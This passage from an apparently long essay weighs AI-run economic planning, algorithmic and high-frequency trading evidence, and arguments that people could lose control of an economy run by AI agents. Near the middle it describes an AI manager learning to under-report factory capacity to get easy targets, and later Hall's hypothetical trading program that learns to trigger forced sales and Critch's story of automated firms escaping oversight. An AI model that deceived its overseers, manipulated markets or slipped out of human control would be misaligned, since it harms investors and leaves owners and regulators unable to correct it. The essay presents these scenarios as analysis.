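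Hayek thought prices dealt with all this efficiently. If a tin mine closes or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises. Its users then buy less, and makers of substitutes find more customers, although hardly any of them know the cause. Hayek claimed only that they all move in the right direction, not that they adjust perfectly.

This also explains his quarrel with Joseph Schumpeter, an economist who had argued that by valuing final goods, consumers also value the means of production. If bread were again worth 2 points but the village had 170 hours of labour instead of 100, it would put all its grain into beer. A sack of grain would then be worth 3 points and another hour of labour nothing, though nobody's tastes had changed. So a planner who knew exactly what people wanted would still need to know what was available, and often only people on the spot know that.

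The claim about statistics is less convincing now than it was in 1945, when telling a ministry about ten damp sacks would have taken a clerk and a form. Today a cheap sensor could report the moisture in every sack, and a database could store each reading separately. Cockshott and Cottrell's weekly plans would also shorten the delay between a change and the response. AI may even capture some tacit knowledge, which people use but can't put into words, as Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model assumes. P2P Foundation's *Computer Advances Cannot Replace the Market-Based Discovery Process*, a wiki page, quotes Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, predicting that access to all kinds of data will make the planned economy grow over three decades.

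In *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, Dapprich and Greenwood reply to Boettke and Candela that technology does affect whether planning is feasible. Dapprich and Greenwood have the better case here, because part of Hayek's argument was that moving information to the centre is hard, and technology has made it far easier.

The weakness of purchase data, however, is that it exists only where goods are sold at a price. Davidson (2024), in *The economic institutions of artificial intelligence*, uses an example of Kiesling's to argue that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody has to choose. Most people couldn't say how much they would pay for a can of sparkling water until they had walked five miles beside a lake on a hot day and found a café selling one for $1.49. Davidson accepts that an AI system with weather reports and sales records could forecast how many cans the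 café will sell. But the sales records exist only because the café offered the water at a price. A planner who kept the shops, as Cockshott and Cottrell intend, would still have this information. A planner who gave the water away would learn who takes it, but not what they would give up for it.

In *The Epistemic Impossibility of Economic Calculation*, Karadimas (2023) argues that no advance in AI could solve Hayek's problem. He says that people on the spot observe local events directly, while a distant planner has only a representation of them, which always leaves something out. But a price is also a representation, and it leaves out nearly everything, which Hayek considered its great merit. Karadimas also argues that prices leave some knowledge problems unsolved. His distinction favors markets over planners only if a planner's data leave out more of what matters than prices do, and the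 distinction alone doesn't establish that.

### Things that nobody knows yet

The damp sacks exist whether or not anyone reports them, but two later Austrians, Israel Kirzner and Don Lavoie, put more weight on opportunities that nobody has noticed. In Kirzner's account, an entrepreneur discovers a chance of profit that no one, herself included, had seen before. A sensor can't detect it, and a planner can't ask about it in a survey. The village's equations include quantities for beer and bread, but nobody can use them to test the idea of a cake until the baker has thought of it.

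Lavoie argued in 1985 that a computer "knows" only what its programmer has explicitly told it. Davidson concedes that this doesn't describe LLMs, which learn from text. He still thinks AI looks backwards, because all its data comes from the past, whereas entrepreneurs look forwards. But entrepreneurs also have only the past to learn from, so he needs to show that people can go beyond their experience in a way AI can't. He relies on a 2023 study of how models cope with tasks unlike their training data. The models were small and trained on sequences of numbers rather than language, so the study is weak evidence about what LLMs can do, let alone later systems. Davidson allows that models may get better at unfamiliar tasks.

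Martinelli, in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, tries to find an argument that no progress in AI could overturn. He sorts agents by where their goals come from. A speed camera responds when a car goes too fast. A chess program chooses its own moves, but only to win a game that somebody else set it to play. A person can abandon the game and go for a walk. Martinelli calls only this last kind of agent proactive, and argues that entrepreneurs have to be proactive. When somebody decides to import copper, for example, traffic in the Suez Canal starts to matter to her business, and no planner could have identified it as relevant beforehand. Governments take their goals from their members, and AI systems take theirs from developers, data and users. He concludes that neither can do an entrepreneur's job and that planning a whole economy is therefore impossible in principle.

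Much here depends on what counts as a new goal. Martinelli's entrepreneur imports copper to make a profit. An AI agent told to make a profit might also decide to import copper, and start watching the canal. Its owner would have chosen the final goal, but nobody would have told it about copper. Martinelli considers whether a future AI with general, human-like intelligence could be proactive, but assumes that nobody can build one. That assumption is a prediction about technology, so the impossibility is less a matter of principle than he suggests.

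People in a planned economy could have ideas as easily as people in a market, but they would need the planner's approval to try them. In a market, a baker with an idea for a cake needs only one willing lender out of many, and if the cake fails, he and the lender lose money. Under a single planner, one refusal is enough to stop him. Faster computers don't change this, although a planner could set aside some grain and labour for people to experiment with. Supporters of planning would need to explain who gets these resources and what happens to those who waste them.

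### When the answer decides who gets what

Even if people know all the relevant facts, they may have good reason to lie about them. Suppose the planner distributes bread free and asks the people who eat it how much they value it. The true answer is 2 points a batch, but they say 4. At that value the best plan is 80 batches and no beer. The computer scores this plan at 320 points, but it is worth only 160, less than the 180 from the plan based on true answers. The bread eaters get 20 extra batches and the beer drinkers get nothing, so next year the beer drinkers will exaggerate too.

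Managers have similar reasons to mislead. Hayek asked what would stop the heads of Lange's state enterprises from cheating. Yuri Maltsev, an economist who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, writes in a foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay that Soviet planners made the problem worse by setting an enterprise's profit as a percentage of its costs. The more an enterprise spent, the more profit it made.

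An AI manager could learn to under-report its factory's capacity if the planner trains it by reinforcement learning and rewards it for meeting targets. If a low report leads to an easy target, the training will favour low reports, much as a bonus would with a human manager. This is a reason to doubt Davidson's suggestion that delegating to machines shouldn't create this kind of conflict because they don't pursue their own interests by deceit.

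A better remedy is to charge people for what others lose because of their answers. William Vickrey worked out a version of this for auctions in 1961, and later economists extended it. We can treat the village's bread eaters as one person and the beer drinkers as another. Without the bread eaters, the village would make 50 barrels, worth 150 points to the drinkers.

- If the bread eaters are honest, the drinkers get 20 barrels, worth 60 points. The bread eaters therefore pay the difference of 90, receive bread worth 120, and gain 30.
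- If the bread eaters exaggerate, the drinkers get no beer. The bread eaters then pay 150 for bread worth 160, and gain only 10.

The rule gives people a reason to be honest, but it has drawbacks. People must pay with something they would rather keep, which brings back something like money. Groups can still gain by coordinating their lies. The planner also has to calculate a separate plan leaving out each participant in turn, and the incentive to be honest can fail if the plans are only approximately optimal, as Cockshott and Cottrell's would be. More computing power would help with the extra plans, but people would still need payments that give them a reason to answer truthfully.

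### Why large firms can plan

Some companies are larger than some countries, and they plan internally with apparent success. Supporters of planning ask why a government couldn't do the same. Mises answered in 1920 that companies, unlike a state that owns everything, can use outside prices in their accounts. Murray Rothbard, a later American economist of the Austrian school, argued that this limits the size of firms, because a firm that owned every stage of production would have no outside price for any of its inputs and could no longer calculate.

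Davidson applies Rothbard's argument to AI. He expects AI to make more planning possible inside firms, though not necessarily better planning, and thinks firms will still depend on outside markets. He cites General Motors as evidence. The company had set up elaborate central controls by the early 1920s, but when sales fell in 1924, it turned out to lack reliable figures on how many of its cars customers were buying. Its president, Alfred Sloan, introduced regular reports from dealers and paid another firm for data on new car registrations.

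General Motors lacked a count of cars, not a price, and it solved the problem by collecting the count. Davidson reads the episode as a sign that planners need outside markets, but it fits at least as well with the view that planners mostly need better data. Rothbard's limit may still exist, but studying today's firms can't confirm it, because even the largest buy and sell at outside prices.

### Keeping prices and adding AI

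A third view, between the two camps, is that AI should help people use prices rather than replace prices. Karadimas finds it in several recent Austrian papers, including Boettke and Candela's. In the village, the baker's AI system might predict from the first few days of poor sales that bread is losing its value, and advise him to order less grain. Grain would become cheaper sooner, and the brewer would benefit without seeing the baker's data. AI agents could also bargain on people's behalf. The electricity grid, where a computer calculates prices from the plant owners' offers, is closer to planning than these uses of AI.

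Some socialists also want to leave more decisions to people on the spot. ZNetwork's *How to Make a Pencil* proposes to combine algorithms with agreed procedures that let people bring their practical knowledge and aims into the plan. Martinelli leaves such decentralised schemes for a separate paper, so his argument doesn't rule them out. They may not be far from AI-assisted markets in how they deal with Hayek's problem. They differ more over ownership and who bears the loss when an idea fails.

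The Soviet record can't settle the dispute, because planners had slow computers, no market prices for inputs and managers with reasons to mislead them, and their failures don't show which of these mattered most. A more useful test would be to split a large company's factories into two groups. In one group, an AI system would allocate supplies using physical data and shadow prices it calculated itself, with no access to the market prices of those supplies. Factories in the other group would buy supplies from one another and from outside the company. The trial would have to last long enough to include unexpected shortages and new products, and managers' pay would have to depend on their results, so that they had a reason to lie.

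If the planned factories kept up throughout, little would remain of Mises's argument about inputs, and Hayek's would be much weaker. If they kept up in ordinary months but fell behind after surprises, that would support Hayek. If they fell behind only on new products, that would support Kirzner. Even a clear success wouldn't show that a planner could do without market prices, because the company would still sell to customers at those prices.

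Testing Martinelli's claim requires a different trial, in which an AI agent gets a budget and has to find profitable products that nobody told it to look for. Anthropic's shop was an early attempt at something similar, but one unprofitable shop is too little evidence to settle the question.

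## The case that fast automated markets allocate better, and the dispute over speed

Defenders of automated markets share Hayek's view of prices, but think people are slow and expensive when they set them. If a program can do a market maker's work for less, investors will lose less to the gap between bids and offers. If programs react to news sooner, fewer people will trade at a wrong price. And if an AI agent can find a supplier and settle terms in minutes, some deals that are now too much trouble to arrange will go ahead. Economists have measured the effects of automation on trading costs and prices for about two decades, but quick search by AI agents is still mostly a forecast.

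### Narrower gaps between bids and offers

Trading in US shares became much cheaper in the early 2000s, just as algorithmic trading spread. Trading programs may have been the cause, but in theory they could also have made trading more expensive. A market maker with a good program can watch many stocks at once and afford to quote a narrow gap between its buying and selling prices. But other traders can use programs to find outdated quotes and trade against them before the market maker reacts. A market maker who expects such losses will quote a wider gap.

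To find out which effect was larger, Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, studied the New York Stock Exchange's switch to automated quotes in 2003. Until then, clerks on the exchange floor had typed in each stock's best bid and offer by hand, and could barely keep up. The new software published a new quote whenever the order book changed. This helped trading programs far more than people, because the programs could react at once. The exchange started with six large stocks on 29 January, added more than 200 over the next two months and switched the rest on 27 May, so the researchers could compare stocks that had the software with stocks that did not yet have it.

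The researchers followed 1,082 stocks for eight months. Among the largest fifth of companies, the number of electronic messages rose by about half, which suggests much more algorithmic trading. The gap between quoted buying and selling prices narrowed by roughly a tenth, and the distance between the midpoint of that gap and the price investors paid fell by 0.17 basis points, or 17 cents on a $10,000 trade. Traders also offered slightly fewer shares at the best prices, but the researchers calculated that even someone placing a large order gained. They found no clear effect for small companies, perhaps because the exchange switched most of those stocks on the same day, which left little to compare.

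After the change in 2003, investors paid less to trade, but market makers earned more. Suppose an investor buys at £10.01 when the midpoint is £10.00, and five minutes later the midpoint has risen to £10.004. The market maker has lost 0.4p of the investor's 1p to the price rise and kept 0.6p. After the change, these losses shrank by more than investors' costs did, so market makers kept more. Hendershott and colleagues suspect that programs were better than people at withdrawing outdated quotes in time, and that too few firms had good programs at first for competition to remove the extra profit.

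The paper's final version appeared in 2011. Its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), adds that quotes became more informative. More of the news entered prices through revised quotes, and less through trades in which somebody lost money on an outdated quote.

### How quickly news enters prices

When a large sale lowers a price, the fall may reflect news or be a temporary error. Traders make prices more accurate if they sell early when the fall reflects news and buy when it is an error.

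Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2013), in *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, examined whether fast traders make prices more accurate. Nasdaq gave them data that identified the trades of 26 high-frequency firms in 120 US stocks during 2008 and 2009. These firms accounted for about 42% of trading in large stocks and 18% in small ones. The researchers used a statistical model to split each stock's price, second by second, into a lasting part and a temporary error. On balance, the fast firms bought before lasting rises, sold before lasting falls and traded against the errors, even on the most volatile days. In large stocks, $10,000 of unexpected net buying by these firms was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.21 basis points.

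The fast firms' trades predicted prices only three or four seconds ahead. Some of what they anticipated may have been other investors' orders rather than news about companies. Brogaard and colleagues cite Hirschey, who found in similar Nasdaq data that fast firms' orders in one second predict other investors' orders soon afterwards. Brogaard and colleagues also acknowledge that slower traders bear a cost when they trade with someone better informed, and that nobody knows how those traders would have behaved without the fast firms.

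Other studies agree that fast traders are important in price discovery but disagree about how much investors gain. Carrion (2012), in *Essays in empirical market microstructure*, found more efficient prices in Nasdaq's data but only small effects on the gap between bids and offers. A seminar abstract from Imperial College London attributes 60–80% of price discovery to high-frequency traders, mostly through the orders they leave on the book. That share can overstate their contribution, because the first trader to react gets the credit even if others would have moved the price to the same level a moment later.

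If a price becomes accurate three seconds sooner, that matters to whoever trades in those three seconds, but it is hard to see how it would change which factory gets built. Fast traders seem more useful when they correct temporary price errors. When a pension fund sells a large holding in small pieces all day, its sales push the price down. If fast traders buy whenever the price falls too far, the fund gets more for its shares.

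These studies cover programs that predate modern AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) looked for newer effects in an October 2024 analysis, republished by CNBC Africa. It compared US share price movements 15 seconds after the Federal Reserve released meeting minutes with the movements after 15 minutes. Before 2017 the two seemed unrelated, but since then they have more often gone in the same direction. The minutes are long and complex, so the IMF suggests that language models may be reading them faster than any trader could. The evidence is thin, because the Fed releases only eight sets of minutes a year and the language models of 2017 were crude. Simpler programs that scan for key phrases could have had the same effect.

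The IMF also found that AI-run exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share fund took much more than a year. If many funds did this, other investors would find it easier to trade, but the funds' own clients would pay for the trading. Several of the AI funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, when liquidity was scarce.

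Newer work has added more theory than measurement. Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) models how the design of AI agents could affect liquidity, volatility and efficiency. Its only data are on how share prices responded to announcements about what AI agents can do, and Gong presents them as an illustration rather than a test of the model.

### Cheaper search and bargaining

Most goods and services aren't traded on exchanges. Suppose a carmaker could save £1,500 by buying its steel from a new supplier, but finding the supplier, checking its quality and agreeing a contract would take £2,000 of staff time. The carmaker would keep its current supplier. If AI agents could do the same work for £50, it would switch.

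Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to whole markets in *The Coasean Singularity?*. The title refers to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the cost of making deals determines how firms and markets are organised. In workshop slides, Horton, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) argue that many transaction costs are labour costs and that AI may lower them radically. According to MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, they expect the largest effects where a decision is important, there are many options and one side knows much more than the other, as in renting a flat, where an AI agent might replace the broker.

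Agents could also make the rental market work less well. Suppose 100 people are looking for 100 flats. If each application takes an evening, each person might apply for five, so landlords receive an average of five applications from people who are fairly keen. If agents can apply without any effort, everyone applies for all 100 flats, and each landlord receives 100 applications and can't tell who really wants the flat. Shahidi and colleagues call this congestion. They also warn of price obfuscation, which means making prices hard to compare. If agents can compare every rent, a landlord might advertise a low rent and charge the rest as fees.

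Better rules could help. Landlords could charge a small fee for each application, or a website could limit everyone to ten. AI agents may also make more ambitious rules practical, because they can find out what people want, verify identities and enforce contracts more cheaply. Few people would rank 100 flats, but an agent could question its client for ten minutes and produce the ranking. A central program could then match tenants to flats, which would bring a good deal of planning into the market. Shahidi and colleagues leave whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks as a question for evidence.

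It is also unclear whether cheaper deals would make firms smaller or larger. In Coase's theory, a firm does work itself when buying from outside is too much trouble, so cheaper deals should make firms smaller. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café model, AI favors larger firms because it also makes it cheaper to run many branches from headquarters. The outcome depends on which cost falls further.

Automation might also save money on routine work such as managing a bank's cash. Banks settle large payments to one another individually and in real time. Paying early requires a bank to keep more cash available, but waiting for incoming money delays everyone else. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes simulations in which a general-purpose ChatGPT model made these decisions. Without special training, it kept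 a reserve, gave priority to urgent payments and weighed delay against the cost of cash, much as a careful cash manager does. If such results hold outside a simulation, the saving would come from cheaper staff work and perhaps from less idle cash.

### AI investors and their benchmarks

In 2026, JPMorgan tested whether language models could decide how to divide money between shares and bonds. NDTV Profit's *JPMorgan Builds AI Agents That Beat 60/40 Model in Backtests*, a Bloomberg story, describes agents that sort market conditions into four types according to growth and inflation. They hold more shares when growth is strong and more bonds when the outlook worsens. The bank's researchers backtested eight agents on about two decades of past data. The best agent earned 0.7 percentage points a year more than a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds, and all eight earned more than that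 portfolio relative to the risk they took.

If the standard portfolio earned 7% a year, an extra 0.7 points a year would turn £100 into £441 after 20 years instead of £387. The difference in losses was more striking. The best agent's portfolio fell by at most 19.8%, according to Inc. Russia, while the standard one fell by as much as 37%.

Hindsight could easily produce this result. The models' training text probably contains thousands of accounts of the 2008 crash, so an agent that sells shares in a simulated 2008 may be drawing on articles written in 2009. JPMorgan's strategists warned against trusting "in-sample" answers, which concern a period the models had already learned from. Shaw (2026), in *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried*, reports that the researchers couldn't rule out that the systems had in effect cheated. The 0.7-point figure also comes from the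 best of eight agents, and selecting the top result usually overstates how good that agent is.

A live contest removes the hindsight, because nobody has yet written about next month's prices. Gong mentions one called When Agents Trade, in which LLM agents trade shares and cryptocurrencies. If a contest uses real money, the agents also pay real trading costs. But contests are far too short to detect an advantage like JPMorgan's. If an agent beats its benchmark by 0.7 points a year on average, and luck typically moves the difference by 5 points a year in either direction, it would take about 200 years to distinguish skill from luck by the usual statistical standard. A contest lasting a few months can expose an agent that loses heavily, but the winner may just have been lucky.

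Skilled investing does not necessarily improve the allocation of money. Before costs, investors as a group earn what the market earns, so when one does better than average, others do worse. Suppose an AI agent learns that a company has lost its biggest customer. The agent sells 500 of the company's shares to a pension fund at £10 each, and the price then drops to £9. The agent's owner has avoided a £500 loss, which the pension fund bears instead, and the company's factories and debts are unchanged.

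The trade improves allocation only if the new price changes what somebody does. If the company was about to issue shares at £10 to expand its plant, a lower price might stop it from wasting the money. Learning the truth a month earlier could be valuable for that decision, but learning it a second earlier would hardly ever matter. Some trades do benefit both sides directly, as when a cautious investor sells risky shares to a bolder one, but a return above the benchmark doesn't measure that benefit either. The distinction between private and social gains is central to the main objection to high-frequency trading.

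### The race to hit an outdated quote

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that exchanges' rules reward traders for tiny speed advantages that benefit nobody else, and that investors pay for the resulting race. They don't object to trading by computer.

Suppose five equally fast firms trade our company's shares. One is a market maker offering 100 shares at £10.01, and the other four are looking for outdated quotes.

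1. The shares also trade on a second exchange, where the price jumps to £10.06. All five firms see this at the same moment.
2. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. Each of the other four sends an order to buy 100 shares at £10.01.
3. The messages arrive within millionths of a second of one another, and the exchange processes them one at a time.
4. If the cancellation is first, nobody trades. If an order to buy is first, that firm pays £10.01 for shares worth £10.06 and gains £5, which the market maker loses. The other messages fail.

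If the market maker is only as fast as its rivals, it wins one race in five. With five races a day, it loses four on average, which costs it £20. It earns 1p a share from ordinary investors, so it needs 20 ordinary trades of 100 shares to recover the loss. Each of its rivals makes £5 a day, so it would do better to join them unless it quoted a wider gap between its buying and selling prices, and ordinary investors pay in either case.

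All five firms in this race had the same information. The profit exists because the exchange treats time as continuous and has to put one message first. If one firm buys a faster connection, it wins every race until the others buy one too. Each firm then wins one race in five as before, and all five have paid for the connection. Firms have spent money this way on microwave links, undersea cables and equipment on the roofs of exchanges.

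An AI agent that runs on a language model is too slow to win these races. If it left an order on the book for its owner, it would face the same risk as the market maker, with almost no chance of cancelling in time. Owners of such agents may therefore have to rely on a faster program to manage their orders.

### What the races cost

A race occurs when several firms try to hit or cancel the same quote at almost the same time and some of them fail. For years nobody could count these races, because ordinary market data record completed trades but not failed attempts. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, identified races using the failed messages, which they obtained from the London Stock Exchange for the UK's 350 largest listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015.

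The average stock in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Most often the winner was 5 to 10 millionths of a second ahead of the next firm. In about 4% of races the winner's message had arrived slightly later than the loser's, but random delays inside the exchange's computers put it first.

Races accounted for about 22% of trading in these stocks. Six firms won 82% of them, and much of the activity was those firms trading against quotes that others had posted. The average race was worth only about £2, and in about a fifth of races the trade was losing money a second later. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races together still cost other trades about half a basis point, or roughly 50p on a £10,000 trade. They calculate that ending the races would make liquidity 17% cheaper, since investors paid a little over three basis points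 in total.

They also estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in the world's stock markets. This figure is much less certain, because it assumes that other exchanges resemble London's and that 2015 was a typical year. Budish had also been promoting a remedy for years, but the method is open and the count of races doesn't depend on whether his remedy would work.

These findings are compatible with the benefits that Hendershott and colleagues measured. In 2003 software replaced clerks who could barely keep up, and Aquilina and colleagues note that trading costs fell mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s. Firms then competed over thousandths of a second or more. This suggests that most of the benefit came from automation itself, and that the later move to millionths of a second added little for investors. If so, markets could slow down somewhat and lose little of the benefit.

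### Trading in batches

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange collects orders for a short interval, without showing them to other traders, and then executes them together at a single price. The proposed interval was one second in the 2013 draft and a tenth of a second in the version published in 2015.

In the earlier example, the market maker would now have until the end of the interval to cancel its offer. Rivals that are 10 millionths of a second faster would benefit only if the price jumped in the last 10 millionths of a second of the interval. With an interval of a tenth of a second, a price jump has a one in 10,000 chance of falling in that window.

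Even if the market maker fails to cancel, it loses little, because its rivals now have to compete on price rather than speed. The four of them want to buy 400 shares in total, but only 100 are on sale. Any of them that bids £10.02 will lose to one that bids £10.03, and so on until the price reaches about £10.06. The market maker receives roughly what the shares are worth, although it offered them for £10.01.

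One response is that the problem is too small to justify changing how exchanges work. In 2016 the head of a lobby group for high-frequency traders called widespread racing of this kind "a myth". That claim is hard to defend given the London data, but someone who buys shares once a year will hardly notice 50p. The savings from changing the exchanges would matter more to pension funds and other investors that trade large sums.

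A more serious concern is that restrictions on fast traders can backfire. Brogaard and colleagues warn that curbing them without protecting price discovery could make markets less efficient. They cite a study by Malinova, Park and Riordan of a change in an exchange's message fees. After the change, fast traders became much less active, the gap between bids and offers widened, and private investors paid more to trade. This is good evidence against a crude tax on messages but weaker evidence against batch auctions, which leave programs free to quote as often as they like. In a letter to the US regulator of futures markets, Budish, Cramton and Shim argue that market makers would offer more shares in batches and that small flash crashes would become less likely, though this remains a prediction until an exchange tries it.

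Batch auctions would also be awkward for any exchange that adopted them alone. Aquilina and colleagues noted in 2021 that US shares trade on 16 exchanges and more than 50 other venues. While one exchange collected its orders, prices elsewhere would keep moving, and traders who wanted to trade immediately at a known price would go to a competitor. Exchanges such as Nasdaq already use auctions to open and close the day, but running them all day would be difficult while other venues trade continuously.

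Exchanges may not want to end the speed race, because doing so would make their own fastest connections less valuable. Budish's research suggests that modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and fast connections rather than from trading fees, according to a16z crypto's summary of one of his talks. Some exchanges have proposed a milder remedy called a speed bump, which briefly delays certain orders. Regulators have ruled on several such plans, but as of 2021 they had reached no broad agreement on what to do about the races.

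## The case that people would lose control of an economy run by AI agents

Budish and his colleagues want exchanges to change a rule, and assume that people will still be able to change it. Critics of delegation doubt that people will keep this ability once AI agents run much of the economy. In one scenario they describe, a trading system pursues its goal in a way nobody intended and damages a market before anyone understands what is happening. In another, companies hand over one decision after another, each time for a good reason, until nobody can take them back.

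### Trading programs that make a crisis worse

*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) describes the sudden danger in detail. Hall was a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. He imagined two future trading programs built on deep neural networks, which learn from data by adjusting a huge number of internal values. People can't predict what such a program will do by reading those values. Hall stressed that he was describing possible risks and had seen nothing like them in the market.

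One program, which he called Val, estimates what an asset is worth, buys when the price is too low and sells when it is too high. In calm times Val does better than human traders, so investors move their money to it and the human traders leave. Prices become more accurate, but the market depends on a program that has learned only from the past. Val could fail if conditions change suddenly, or if a flaw in its training makes it misread a tiny change in prices.

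Hall had seen something similar as a young trader in the 1990s. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel prize-winning founders, used the latest mathematics to find mispriced assets, and its rivals hired mathematicians to do the same. When more money follows one strategy, each trade earns less, and funds borrow to keep their returns up. Suppose a fund has £100m of its own and earns 10% a year. If imitators reduce the return on its trades to 2%, the fund has to hold £500m of assets to keep earning £10m, ignoring interest, so it borrows £400m. A 20% fall in prices would then wipe out all £100m of its own money, instead of the £20m it would have lost without borrowing. Long-Term Capital Management almost collapsed after the Russian crisis of 1998, and the Federal Reserve had to coordinate a rescue.

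Hall's other program, Flo, studies traders rather than companies. Suppose Flo predicts that some funds will soon have to sell a share priced at £10. It sells 1,000 borrowed shares, waits for the forced sales to push the price to £8, buys the shares back and makes £2,000. If Flo's own selling forces more funds to sell and the price drops to £7, it makes £3,000. Reinforcement learning would reward the larger profit, so Flo could learn to set off forced sales even though nobody programmed it to. On an ordinary day there might be no forced sellers to exploit, so its owner would see nothing unusual.

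Val's owner asked it to value assets correctly, and it doesn't. Flo makes money, as its owner asked, but the request didn't account for the harm to everyone else. This difference matters for control because Val's owner will see losses and want to fix the program, while Flo's owner will see profits and have little reason to change it.

Hall suggests training such agents on the regulators' rule book and testing whether they have learned to follow the rules or only to avoid getting caught. He would also hold managers responsible for whatever their programs do, including any trouble that results from choosing a complex model over a simpler one. Some firms already avoid much of the danger by using deep learning only to find trading signals, then trading on them with simpler, more predictable programs.

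Human traders can also profit from making a fall worse, and market-abuse law exists to stop them. Flo would be a new kind of trader because it finds such tactics by trial and error and can't be questioned about its intentions in the usual way. But Val and Flo are a thought experiment, which shows how a crisis could happen but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

### The gradual argument

People could gradually lose control of the economy even without a crash or a misbehaving program. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the economy serves people fairly well mainly because it depends on them. Companies need workers, workers spend their wages, and companies make what workers will buy. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI did the work, wages would no longer connect what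 people contribute to what companies produce.

In 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch told a story of how this could happen in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies adopt AI software that manages staff and recommends decisions, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies in building, materials and utilities start to deal mostly with one another, because they agree on terms faster than anyone else. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so courts that look for harm to consumers find none. Regulators can't follow how the companies produce so much. By the time people see that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too heavily to shut them down. The story ends with industry using up the farmland and water, and humanity dying out.

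Critch then varies the story so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of losing their customers to digital currencies. The ending stays the same, because competition favours faster production no matter who takes each step. If he is right, correcting one company or one AI system wouldn't help, since another would take its place.

The argument can be reduced to five premises:

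1. Handing decisions to AI agents usually pays.
2. Competition drives out companies that keep people in charge.
3. People lose the skill and knowledge they would need to take the decisions back.
4. People lose the income and bargaining power that make companies serve them.
5. Owners, voters and courts don't stop the process in time.

### Whether competition forces companies to delegate

Delegating some tasks to programs clearly gives an advantage. Hall remembers preparing trades before the release of US employment figures and rushing to place the right one. He says no sensible person now expects to make money that way. Programs took over this work within one career, and traders who refused to use them would have lost out. But success at reacting to a number depends almost entirely on speed. The advantage is less certain in most other work, and fewer than one in ten of the firms the Bank of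 England asked expected to have an agent executing trades within a year.

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies with strict human oversight to become uncompetitive. How quickly that happens depends on what the oversight costs. Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent makes 1,000 purchases a day and earns £3 on each. If a clerk checks every purchase for £1 each, the checks take a third of the profit, and a rival that skips them can undercut the wholesaler. Checking only the 20 largest purchases costs £20 a day, less than 1% of the profit, and a person still reviews the decisions that could ruin the wholesaler.

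So competition pushes companies hard towards full delegation where every decision is small or urgent, and much less where a few large decisions matter most. Some customers may pay more for a supervised service, and Critch mentions research on industries in which competition has raised standards. A government could also require every company to make the same checks, so that none gained by skipping them. In one of Critch's variants, this fails because some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. That is a problem for companies whose goods cross borders easily, but less of one for shops, hospitals and local banks.

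### Whether people could take the decisions back

Companies can reverse delegation, which is the obvious objection to the gradual argument, but doing so becomes harder over time. In the first year, a company that dislikes its purchasing agent could probably cancel the contract and hire buyers. After ten years, its former buyers will have retired, and its suppliers may deal only with other companies' agents. If every company has delegated purchasing, there will also be few experienced buyers to hire.

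Kulveit and colleagues add that the loss of skill can start before AI is good enough to do the job. If students expect AI to take over purchasing, few will train for it, and companies will spend less on teaching it. The shortage of skilled purchasing staff then gives companies another reason to automate.

A company could guard against this by having a few buyers handle a tenth of its purchases by hand. They would be slower than the agent, which would add to the company's costs, and rivals trying to save money might not do the same. Most companies will probably keep a weaker form of control by switching to another supplier's agent when the first one disappoints. Switching works only if the other agents don't share the fault, and although it lets the owner choose between agents, it doesn't preserve anyone's understanding of purchasing. The Bank's survey suggests that many financial firms are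 already in this position, since they rely on suppliers' assurances for most of the important systems they buy.

Some delegation is hard to reverse because the new way is better. No exchange could go back to having clerks type in each quote, and hardly any investor would want it to. Irreversibility is a reason for alarm only if people come to regret a change and can't undo it. So far there is little evidence on whether this has happened.

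### Who the economy would serve

Customers can influence what companies sell only if they have money to spend, which limits the argument by defenders of delegation, who think customer choice will keep companies in line however automated they become. Suppose an economy produces goods worth 100, of which 60 go to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of companies. AI then triples production to 300, while wages fall to 15 and owners receive 285. If everybody owns shares, or if the government taxes the owners and divides the proceeds, ordinary people can spend more than before and companies will compete for their business, but if a few families own everything, companies will mostly serve those families.

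AI agents don't decide what the economy produces in either case. Most people may well lose power, but they lose it to other people, and a change in taxes or ownership could correct that. Kulveit and colleagues accept that dividends or a basic income could keep people comfortable. They call the result relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but have less and less say. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and food, so they can't afford even those.

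For people to lose control of the economy, something other than a person has to command the money. Critch's network of companies shows how that might happen. A company that reinvests all its profit and grows by 10% a year will be about 17 times as large after 30 years, while one that pays out half its profit and grows by 5% will be only about four times as large. Companies that pay their owners nothing could therefore come to dominate the economy, mostly building more factories for one another.

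Even when a company reinvests rapidly, its owners still have control because they can order it to stop building and pay a dividend, and an AI manager that does what they want will obey. They lose control only if such orders stop working. That may happen because of a fault in the AI, if the managers were never fully obedient, or because the owners gave up their own powers. For example, a board might tell its AI manager to ask for approval less often because waiting loses deals, then find a few years later that it doesn't know enough to give a sensible order. The second route seems more likely for companies that copy their rivals, and it can happen without the AI disobeying anyone.

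### Whether anyone would stop it

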